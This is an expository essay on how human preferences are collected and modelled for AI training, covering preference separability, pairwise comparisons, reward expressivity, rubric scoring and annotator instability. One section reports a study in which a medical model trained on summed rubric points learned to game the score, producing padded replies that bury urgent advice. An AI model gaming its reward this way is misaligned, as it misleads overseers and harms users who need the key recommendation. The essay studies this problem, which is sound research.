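Suppose a voter would like either a pool or a library, but would rather have neither than both because she thinks having both would ruin the town. The two proposals are voted on separately, so she has to guess the result of one vote to decide how to cast the other. If every voter has these same preferences and expects the other proposal to fail, they all vote yes twice, both proposals pass, and the town gets the outcome that everyone ranks last. Voting on each proposal separately is safe when preferences are separable, meaning that what a voter wants on one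 proposal doesn't depend on the result of the other, but it generally fails when they are inseparable. *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) examines this difficulty.

Voters are at least better placed than annotators, because they can see every question on the ballot and may be able to tell from opinion polls how the other votes will go.

Brams and colleagues discuss letting people vote directly on combinations of results. Three propositions have only eight combinations, so a voter could mark all those she finds acceptable. Nobody could mark every acceptable combination of a chatbot's replies to all possible prompts, but a person could compare two systems on a small set of conversations shown side by side.

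### When choices hide the strength of a preference

Comparisons of single cases can also mislead when value is a plain sum over cases. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) describes a language model as a set of answering strategies learned during its initial training on text. Later training changes only which strategy the model uses for which requests. The model can't distinguish between all requests, so it often has to use one strategy for a group of different requests. Training aims to maximize average value over all requests, and it has unlimited, error-free comparisons of which of any two strategies gives the better reply to any request.

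Their simplest example has three requests that the model can't tell apart and three strategies. These values fit it:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Request 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Request 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |

Strategy C is best overall, although it doesn't come first on any request. Standard RLHF is equivalent to a voting method called the Borda count, according to earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite. Here, the Borda count gives a strategy one point for each rival it beats on each request. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so RLHF selects A.

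A cleverer method would have the same problem if it used only the comparisons. If C's value were 0.1 on every request, each comparison would come out as before, but C's total would be 0.3 and A really would be best. The method couldn't distinguish this situation from the original, so it would get at least one wrong.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version. They measure the loss as distortion, which *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) explains as the gap in value between the best option and the chosen one in the worst case consistent with the ballots. For any initial model and any training method, some set of values exists for which the best achievable average exceeds the method's by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The theorem applies when requests far outnumber both the strategies and the distinctions the model can draw between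 requests. It shows that such values exist, but the loss may be much smaller for the values people actually hold.

Noise in people's choices could make the method work if it has the right form, because the frequency of each choice would then reveal the strength of preference that a single choice hides. Under the usual Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose A over C on the first request about 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1, and about 71% of the time when it is 0.9. Zhao and colleagues respond that nobody can verify this formula in practice, and that a similar one doesn't help. Suppose people choose in proportion to value, so that a reply with twice the value of its rival is chosen two times in three. Multiplying every value for one request by ten then changes no frequency, so the choices can't show which requests matter most. Under this formula the bound grows in proportion to the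 number of strategies, faster than the square root of that number.

They think the problem affects reasoning in particular. A model that stops to check and correct its work does well across many problems, but on an easy one it looks long-winded. For each of 50 questions, they took two correct answers, one that backtracked and one that didn't, and had the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them in place of a human annotator. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. This illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test human preferences.

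An earlier theorem that Zhao and colleagues cite shows that adding a few numerical ratings to the comparisons can limit this loss by keeping the distortion below a fixed bound. The number of ratings needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

In the parcel example, ratings of single cases would not show how strongly the woman feels about equality. If she had to score "the first parcel goes to the relative" from 0 to 10, she still wouldn't know who was getting the second. Someone would have to ask her about both parcels together.

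## Experiments on how people and reward models judge wholes

Psychologists asked people to judge several outcomes together long before anyone trained a language model on preferences. Their experiments show that people care how outcomes are arranged in time, and that people can make mistakes when judging a whole that they can't make when judging one part.

### Dinners in sequence

In one survey in George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec's *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993), most respondents preferred a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant to one at a local Greek restaurant. Of those who did, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. Loewenstein and Prelec then offered them both dinners, a month apart, and 57% put the Greek dinner first.

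This is odd if people value a plan by adding up the values of its dinners, each reduced by some percentage for every month of delay. Delaying the better dinner would then lose more value than delaying the worse one, so anyone who wants the French dinner sooner would put it first, and at most 20% would have started with the Greek dinner. But the result rules out only this kind of sum. The answers could still fit a sum in which the same dinner can have any value in each month.

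Another of their surveys also tests the looser sum. Respondents chose between plans A and B for five Saturday evenings, and then between plans C and D. In every plan, they ate at home on the second and fourth Saturdays.

| Plan | Saturday 1 | Saturday 3 | Saturday 5 | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | French | Home | Home | 11% |
| B | Home | French | Home | 89% |
| C | French | Home | Lobster | 49% |
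| D | Home | French | Lobster | 51% |

The fifth Saturday is the same within each pair, so if people chose by adding up the value of each Saturday, it wouldn't affect their choice, and everyone who chose B would also choose D. At least 38% of respondents chose B and C instead. They seem to have wanted a single treat in the middle and two treats well apart, so their preference about the French dinner depended on what happened on the fifth Saturday.

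Respondents had both plans in front of them, so faulty memory can't explain this. They may have mispredicted what they would enjoy, since the dinners were imaginary. The wording may also have encouraged them to look for a pattern. In a further survey, about nine in ten people said they would visit an unpleasant aunt before visiting friends when the visits fell on consecutive weekends, but only about half said so when the visits were six months apart. People seem to prefer improvement within whatever they see as one sequence, and whoever writes the question influences what they see that way.

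A follow-up experiment could show respondents their two answers side by side and explain how those answers conflict with a sum of the parts. Respondents who then keep both answers and give the spacing as their reason are valuing the whole. Researchers could also test people's predictions by letting them live through both plans and choose again.

### Cold water

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson, Charles Schreiber and Donald Redelmeier had 32 men hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the men held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt. The men then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. Among those whose pain had eased during the extra 30 seconds, about 80% chose it.

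The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more, so adding up the pain of each moment could not make it the better trial. Kahneman and his colleagues explained the choice by how people remember such episodes. The remembered pain depends mostly on the worst moment and the last moment, and hardly on how long the episode lasted. The worst moment was about the same in both trials, but the longer one ended more gently.

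A person could value an ordeal that eases off, just as Loewenstein and Prelec's respondents valued a plan that improves. Kahneman thought the men had simply made a mistake. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he predicted that they would certainly have chosen the shorter trial if asked whether they wanted the full 90 seconds in the water or only the first part, but he noted that the experimenters hadn't put the question that way. Asking it would be the right test, because if the men had read the temperatures and durations of both trials and still chosen the longer one, a faulty memory of the pain could not explain the choice. Even then, some might have accepted 30 seconds of milder pain in exchange for a better memory, which is a later benefit that a sum could include.

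An annotator who rates a long conversation for preference data after reading it relies partly on memory, so a strong final reply may raise the rating more than it should. Asking about the whole conversation captures what comparisons of its parts miss, but it doesn't guarantee a considered judgement.

### Adding up the steps of a clip

In research on robots and games, the whole is a clip of behaviour and the parts are its steps. Researchers still score a clip as Christiano and colleagues did, by summing its step rewards, and call this sum the partial return. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 350 human comparisons of routes for an off-road robot. They scored each route as a sum of step rewards, with later steps counting for less.

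Some simple tasks can't be expressed in this way. Suppose a robot passes two junctions, and its designer wants it to turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards at the second. The good routes earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂, and the bad routes earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂. Each pair of routes has the same total reward, so the good routes can't both score higher than the bad ones. The woman who wanted one parcel to go to each person had a preference of the same form.

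Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) analyse a task with this structure in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They also mention a more everyday task, in which a robot on a grid must "always move the same direction". It may always go north or always go east, for example, but it may not mix directions. No reward that depends only on the robot's position and current move can make the four ways of doing this better than all other behaviour. Abel and colleagues prove that such failures occur whether the designer lists acceptable ways of behaving, ranks ways of behaving, or ranks the resulting trajectories.

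Abel and colleagues measured how common the problem is by generating random tasks in small artificial environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks could not be expressed by any reward, and more tasks were inexpressible when the acceptable ways of behaving differed greatly from each other. Random tasks may not resemble the goals people have, so these frequencies are weak evidence about human preferences. An efficient procedure can take a task and an environment and either find a suitable reward or show that none exists. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

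*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) identifies the conditions a person's goals must meet for summed reward to capture them. According to the summary in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the person's preferences must satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth. The four require that the person can compare any two options, ranks them consistently, treats no outcome as infinitely better than another, and doesn't change the ranking of two gambles when the same alternative is mixed into both. The fifth says, roughly, that a step contributes the same amount whatever follows it. *Three Dogmas* points out that a reward function cannot represent goals a person finds incomparable, since that would violate the first axiom. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for three kinds of goal that reward functions have trouble expressing: those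 with several objectives, those that are sensitive to risk, and "modal" goals about what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

A reward function can handle the robot at the junctions if the reward for the second turn depends on the first turn. This is the richer description of parts discussed earlier, and it has the same drawback, because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length.

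### Letting history count

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) presents a reward model that can use history without listing every case. The model gives each step in a clip a reward that depends on all the steps before it, multiplies that reward by a weight that depends on the entire clip, and adds up the results. A fall at the end of a run could thus count for more than the fifty ordinary steps before it. If every weight is 1 and no reward depends on earlier steps, the model reduces to the usual sum of per-step rewards.

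They fitted this model and two alternatives to the same human comparisons, then trained simulated robots on the learned rewards. One alternative was the usual step reward, and the other was an older type of network that also tracks history. As a baseline, they trained robots on each benchmark's built-in reward. The scores below are averages over several tasks.

| Type of task | Benchmark's own reward | Step reward | Older history model | Preference Transformer |
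|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Preference Transformer beat the step reward in all three groups, by a wide margin in two. But the older history model did worse than the step reward with the robot arm, so allowing for history isn't enough by itself. The benchmark's own reward, which scores single steps, gave the best average in each group, so the results also don't show that the goals themselves involved history. History seems to have helped the model interpret people's choices, even though a step reward could express the goal behind them.

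Kim and colleagues justify the weights partly by citing Kahneman's later work on how strongly people respond to remarkable moments. The cold-water experiment suggests that such moments can distort a judgement as well as reveal a value. Kim and colleagues used the weights only to fit people's choices, and trained the robots on the history-dependent step rewards without them. Leaving out the weights could filter out an excessive response to a dramatic moment, or it could discard something people really cared about, and the experiments don't show which.

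### Looking past the end of a clip

Another explanation for people's choices is that they consider what will happen after the clip stops. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, imagine two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. One clip ends just before the car crashes, while in the other the car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the first has the higher summed reward, but few people would choose it.

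They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

regret = best total from the start − (reward during the clip + best total from the end)

Suppose a robot loses a point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the goal, earning −2 and ending three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another, it takes two steps in the wrong direction, also earning −2 but ending seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Summed reward predicts an even split between the clips, while the Bradley-Terry formula applied to regret predicts that about 98% of choices will favour the first.

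Knox and colleagues collected human choices between clips from a grid-based driving game and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. The rewards they learned with the regret model also tended to produce better behaviour. They proved that unlimited choices made according to regret contain enough information to recover a reward with the same best behaviour, while choices made according to summed reward sometimes don't.

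The regret model predicted people's preferences better than a model that adds up only the rewards within a clip, but this isn't evidence that people value a clip as an inseparable whole. The goal in the regret model is still a sum of step rewards, and regret is itself a sum of the reward lost through each choice. The regret model differs in assuming that viewers also count steps they haven't been shown. The two models make the same predictions when both clips start in the same place and run until the task is over, and actions have predictable results, because there are then no unseen steps to count.

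*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) avoids part of the dispute by comparing full trajectories. But its experiments simulated the comparisons with a Bradley-Terry model of summed reward, so they didn't test whether people judge full trajectories by their summed reward.

Viewers can also be wrong about what comes next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A viewer wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, so she prefers a clip in which it heads left. A learner that uses regret and assumes she understands the grid will infer that she values the left edge itself. Marklund and Van Roy instead add the reward during the clip to the viewer's own estimate of what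 will follow, and learn both from her choices. They prove that this recovers her goals even when her estimate is mistaken, but the proof assumes that a summed reward expresses her preferences over complete futures.

Which preference model best fits people's choices also depends on what researchers show, teach and ask them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) kept the rewards fixed and tried to change how participants chose based on them. Showing participants each clip's summed reward or regret, or training them to follow a particular model, made their choices conform closely to the model the researchers had picked. Rewording the question had significant effects for some models in some settings. When participants had to apply their training in a new domain, they no longer conformed to one of the models, possibly because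 of fatigue.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that human feedback reflects both people's preferences and the interface used to collect them. Engineers can use this effect to collect data that suit an algorithm, but a model's good fit to those data may then partly reflect the instructions people were given, not only how they value wholes.

*SP3O* (2026) proposes a preference model between summed reward and regret. It requires the viewer to understand how the agent being judged is likely to continue, but not what the best possible agent would do. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to chains of reasoning. Someone who reads half a solution judges it partly by how she expects it to finish, and a more pessimistic expectation can reverse her choice. Most preference training for language models treats a reply as a single step,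 which makes the competing preference models nearly indistinguishable. They would differ more clearly if developers trained on clips of long conversations or of an agent's work over many steps.

### One score or a list of criteria

A developer can have a judge give a single reply one overall score, or have it mark separate criteria for a program to add up. A rubric's criteria should be "mutually independent units", according to the definition in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). This independence concerns how the criteria are written and checked, but adding up the marks also assumes that the value of meeting each criterion doesn't depend on the rest of the reply.

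Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two ways of scoring replies with the same criteria. A language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. In the explicit version, a judge marked each item separately and a program took a weighted average, with weights of 1 for essential items, 0.9 for avoiding a listed pitfall, 0.7 for important items and 0.3 for optional ones. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the reply one score from 1 to 10. The researchers used each kind of score to train a seven-billion-parameter model.

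The implicit version did best overall, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. But overall scores given without a rubric worked much less well. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, a model trained on rubric-free scores achieved 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric based on a reference answer raised it to 35.9%. So the criteria helped a good deal, even without a fixed formula for combining them.

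HealthBench also complicates the comparison because it grades replies by adding up points for separate criteria. A win for the implicit version on such a test shows that training on an overall score can be a better way to raise a summed score. It can't show that the value of a medical answer isn't a sum, because the test measures only the sum.

A gain for overall judgement could also arise because the hand-picked weights were poor, the judge noticed something the rubric left out, or the marks were on different scales. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can contribute unequally when a judge gives graded marks. If meeting one criterion raises its mark from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another raises its mark from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much.

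To show that criteria interact, an experiment would have to hold them fixed and find a reversal, like the one between the instructions and the warning for the drain cleaner. Asking people to rank all four versions of the reply would be enough. The trials described here didn't do this.

### When a sum becomes the target

The most informative test so far changes only how the scores on individual criteria are combined. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained small language models on medical questions with the usual weighted sum, then graded the replies for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria of the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, agreed by physicians, for whether the reply gets the main decision right for the user.

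Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text.

Adding up points rewards this kind of answer. A reminder to drink water may earn as many points as a correct decision about whether to go to hospital, and it is much easier to produce. To test this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase.

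They then combined the same criteria, word for word, in different ways. When the judge scored the whole list at once, the model regained nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness. When the criteria were grouped, and a group earned points only if the reply met every criterion in it, the model regained a third. Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference, so length alone wasn't the problem.

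Grouping criteria changes how much each one adds to the score. Suppose three criteria each have a weight of 1. If the weights are summed, meeting one criterion always adds 1 point. If the criteria are grouped, a reply gets 3 points for meeting all three and 0 otherwise. If the reply has a 10% chance of meeting each of the other two, meeting the remaining one adds an average of 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03 points. If each chance is 90%, it adds 2.43. Grouped scoring is a simple kind of generalised additive model, in which no criterion belongs to more than one group.

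The experiment is good evidence that how criteria are combined can matter even when their wording is fixed, but it leaves much of the decline unexplained, since more than 60% of it remained when the judge scored the list as a whole. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also proposes a fuller method, which rewrites each group of criteria as one description and adds a condition that cancels the group's points. That method reached an appropriateness of 36.8, still well below the untrained model. Other language models did the grading, although two of them also preferred the untrained model's medical answers when they saw no rubric. The harm isn't general, because the same two preferred the model trained on the sum in writing and dialogue.

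*From Structure to Validity* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It held the criteria and the verdicts on them fixed, and found that changing the weights or arranging the criteria in a hierarchy did not consistently improve how well replies were judged. But every version it compared was some form of weighted sum, and it used the sums to evaluate replies, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a model to earn a high score. A sum may rank ordinary replies well enough and still fail as a training target, because training pushes the model toward unusual replies on which the sum and a judgment of the whole reply disagree.

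Scoring replies against separate criteria still has advantages. A person can check whether a reply mentions a dose or advises a hospital visit, and can see which criterion earned a bad reply its points. An overall score can't be traced this way, and judges who give one tend to favour length and style. In tests by Gunjal and colleagues, model judges of every size were more likely to score a practitioner-approved answer above a deliberately worsened one when given a rubric, and the smaller models improved most.

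An overall verdict can also be right for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the explanations that models and people gave when they picked the same reply. It counted the model's explanation as flawed in 26% of these cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one example, a model and a person chose the same account of the French Revolution. The person had noticed errors in the other account, but the model called both accounts correct and praised the structure of the one it chose. Both figures rest on Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of how closely the explanations matched, so the first is a model's assessment of its own explanations. A mismatch also doesn't always mean a flaw, because two different explanations can both be sound. Still, a judge that picks accounts for their structure will choose wrongly when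 the better-structured one is false.

Developers can combine the two approaches by letting the judge read the criteria and then give one score. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this with a pair of judging models and gives more weight to whichever is more confident. The criteria focus the judge on things a person can check, and the single score allows a missed emergency to outweigh any number of minor merits. However, nobody can tell from the score how the judge weighed the criteria.

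## Repeated measurements of the same people

Preference datasets rarely record the same person's judgement of the same replies twice, so the best evidence on whether people's choices stay the same over time comes from research on a more serious choice, which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public to make this choice in up to five sessions, about two days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons between imaginary patients described by eight facts, such as the years of life a transplant would add, the time spent on the waiting list and the number of past violent crimes. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and the facts in a new order each time so that participants wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people, out of 1,410, who passed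 the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. These 404 may be steadier than a typical annotator, because people who drop out or fail such checks are probably less careful.

### How often answers change

Response instability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated comparison that differ from their most common answer. It averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the comparison. It was lowest when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and higher when the facts were evenly split.

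An instability of 20% is more than halfway from perfect consistency to tossing a coin. Instability is the share of a person's answers that differ from the one she gave most often, so someone who tossed a coin for every answer would score 34 to 38% on average over the six to ten repeats in this study, rather than 50%. Someone who picks Patient A eight times out of ten scores 20%, but two of her ten answers chosen at random will differ more than a third of the time.

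*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier, smaller studies with a similar design. Each ran up to ten sessions over two weeks, and 19 people in one study and 52 in the other gave enough answers to analyse. In the larger study, participants departed from their usual answer 1% of the time or less when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, and 12 to 14% of the time when people disagreed. In one of the disputed cases, Patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years and had one dependent, but had waited two years longer and could work 20 more hours a week. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to every repeated case.

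Accidental selections explain little of this inconsistency. Participants in the larger study were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either. In the disputed cases, participants took 11 to 14 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice, and 9 to 10 seconds when they kept to it. Keswani and colleagues also found that slower answers were somewhat less stable. People probably take longer when a case is close, which complicates any use of response time as a training signal.

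Both teams estimated how close each case was for each person. They used her other answers to work out how much weight she gave each fact, then added up the weighted facts for each patient. She changed her answer more often when the gap between the two totals was smaller, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Under that model, a person whose values never change will still pick the lower-scoring option 20% of the time when the gap between the scores is about 1.4. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this is a difficulty for developers, because a single answer is least reliable in close cases, which reveal the most about where a person draws the line.

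People can change their answers without making a mistake. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims might choose either one each time, while her policy of treating them as equal stays stable. Someone with an inseparable priority, such as giving both kinds of patient an equal share over the two weeks, would switch between them on purpose.

### When the fitted rule changes

Changes in people's values are harder to detect than changes in their answers. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They used every model to predict the choice in 10,000 random comparisons, then measured how far two models of the same person agreed beyond chance. They call low agreement "model instability". Agreement was slightly lower when more time had passed between the sessions (rank correlation −0.12).

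Sixty answers aren't enough to estimate eight weights very precisely, so even a person who never changed would get somewhat different models in different sessions. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by fitting models to answers generated by a fixed rule. These models agreed about 88% of the time, compared with about 80% for models of real people, so more than half of the apparent disagreement would occur without any change. The remaining eight points don't prove that people changed their values, because wavering on close cases also produces models that disagree, and the fixed rule never wavered. A fairer baseline would simulate someone with constant weights and a realistic amount of noise. The decline over time, though weak, is better evidence of real change, because random errors don't become more common when sessions are further apart.

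Keswani and colleagues then split their participants at the median on each kind of stability, which gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with few facts and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more facts, then also narrowed down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Went on using many facts |
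| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most facts and kept changing their weights |

Splitting at the median puts about half the participants on the unstable side however they behave, so the group sizes don't measure how common instability is. The groups are more useful for comparing how well models predict people's choices. When the researchers trained a separate small neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points.

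Much of this difference was inevitable, because a program that always predicts a person's usual answer will still be wrong 20% of the time if she departs from that answer 20% of the time. Training on one session and testing on later ones is more informative. In three of the four tests, the network's error for the group that was unstable in both ways rose as participants answered more questions after the training session. The rise was gradual. For networks trained on the first session, error rose by less than one percentage point each time the number of questions doubled.

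So a model of a person with unstable preferences goes out of date, even within two weeks. But these tests measure only how well a program predicts the same person's later choices, not whether training on steadier answers would produce better decisions about kidneys. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. The results on easy cases are reassuring for ordinary preference data, because people rarely changed their minds when one option was clearly better.

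### Answers from people with no opinion

Some changed answers may be non-attitudes, an idea that Ghafouri and colleagues trace to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People give such answers to be cooperative, or to avoid seeming ignorant.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that preferences can also be unstable because people often construct them while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. A 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate describe the same risk, but people choose differently depending on which one they read. A constructed preference still shows that the person gives weight to the considerations she used, but a differently worded question might have brought others to mind.

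Ghafouri and colleagues add two more types of answer. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as an annotator misreading the task. A genuine preference reflects something the person values, although she may not have settled on it firmly. They recommend discarding or downweighting non-attitudes, improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, fixing the form or screening annotators when artefacts occur, and training on genuine preferences.

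Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that compares the meaning of texts to find similar items that the same person had rated. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

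These figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts and replies. In nearly all the others, only the prompts were identical, and a person who scores two different replies 15 points apart may like one better.

The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. One researcher judged that three of the seven pairs made the same request in different words, and that in the other four one prompt was more harmful. Based on the percentages the paper reports, in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases the person gave the more harmful prompt the higher score, which counts as correct in the paper's closer analysis. That analysis found 78 serious inconsistencies, or 12% of the 673 pairs. In 47 of them, the person scored equivalent prompts more than 30 points apart. In the other 31, the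 person scored the less harmful prompt over 15 points higher than the more harmful one.

Even the prompts treated as equivalent may have differed slightly. In one pair, the first prompt asked how to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the other asked for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator scored them 100 and 0, which is hard to defend. But annotators as a group scored the prompt about alarms 15 points higher on average, so many may have noticed a difference that the researcher considered superficial. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two of them, so two similar prompts in the dataset may be versions that were meant to differ in harm.

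### The same reply, scored twice

PRISM also contains 44 pairs in which the same person gave different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which the paper calls a non-attitude. Another scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The paper calls this a constructed preference, because the reply could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the annotator had in mind. One annotator scored a chatbot reply that merely repeated the user's words at 47 and then 1, and the paper counts the 47 as an artefact.

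These classifications are judgements about what people were thinking. The researchers called a case a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of a preference the scores might reflect. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges fell into this category, largely because of that rule. The researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores. They examined only pairs with different scores, so we can't use the 25 non-attitudes to estimate how often people rate a greeting without having a view of it.

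An annotator can also see identical text in different circumstances. The researchers matched the prompt, the reply and the model, but not the earlier conversation or any other replies on the screen. An annotator might score the friendly greeting 100 beside a rude one and 50 beside a warmer one, without any change in her preferences among the three. She might also be unsure where a greeting belongs on a 100-point scale but always choose a friendly one over a rude one, and a preference pair would record only that choice.

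### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. In the test described in their appendix, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with a score of 50 dividing harmless from harmful. When they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed for 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the reported 18.6% may be their sum, although the paper doesn't explain it. Verdicts change more easily in PluriHarms than in most datasets because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts.

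"Consistent" also has an unusual meaning in this test, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead measured how much a person's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, relative to random sets of that person's scores. Suppose one rater gives 20 to a question about preventing self-injury and 90 to a request for self-injury methods, while another gives both 90. The first rater's scores on the theme vary more and average lower, so she may count as inconsistent and lenient even though she has only drawn a sensible distinction.

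This could explain another of their findings, that the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower on average. They interpret the difference as a bias towards permissive judgements among unreliable raters. The difference might equally show that careful raters don't treat every mention of a dangerous subject as dangerous. They didn't train a reward model on the filtered data, and they say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting would improve one.

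### Telling a change of mind from noise

Suppose a participant in the kidney study considers all eight facts in the first session, but by the fifth considers only the years of life each patient would gain. Keswani and colleagues saw shifts in this direction among people with stable answers, and they offer two explanations, either of which would produce the same choices. She may have got tired and stopped reading the other facts, in which case a developer should probably train on her earlier answers. Or making hundreds of choices may have taught her what she really cares about, in which case the later answers are better.

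The order of a person's answers helps a little in distinguishing a lasting change of mind from wavering. Someone who picks Patient A five times and then Patient B five times has the same instability score as someone who switches back and forth, but only the single switch looks like a change of mind. Repeating questions within a session also helps. If a person's answers differ as often within twenty minutes as they do a week apart, she is wavering and her view hasn't shifted. The kidney study repeated questions both within and between sessions, but its measure of response instability pools the two. These checks can't show whether a lasting shift came from reflection or from boredom, which can also set in gradually and last until the end of the study.

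To find out, researchers need evidence other than more choices. They could show the participant two of her conflicting answers and ask which she stands by and why. They could also test her again after a long rest. If she goes back to considering all eight facts, tiredness is the likelier explanation. To test the effect of tiredness directly, they could give a random half of the participants fewer comparisons per session.

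Asking for reasons also has limits. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions to explain how they had decided. People with stable answers tended to say that more facts mattered to them than their choices seemed to depend on. Because participants were asked only at the end, their explanations couldn't show why an answer had changed in the second week. Asking soon after each change would be better, though people can also invent a reason for a change that was just a mistake.

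### Whether a richer noise model is enough

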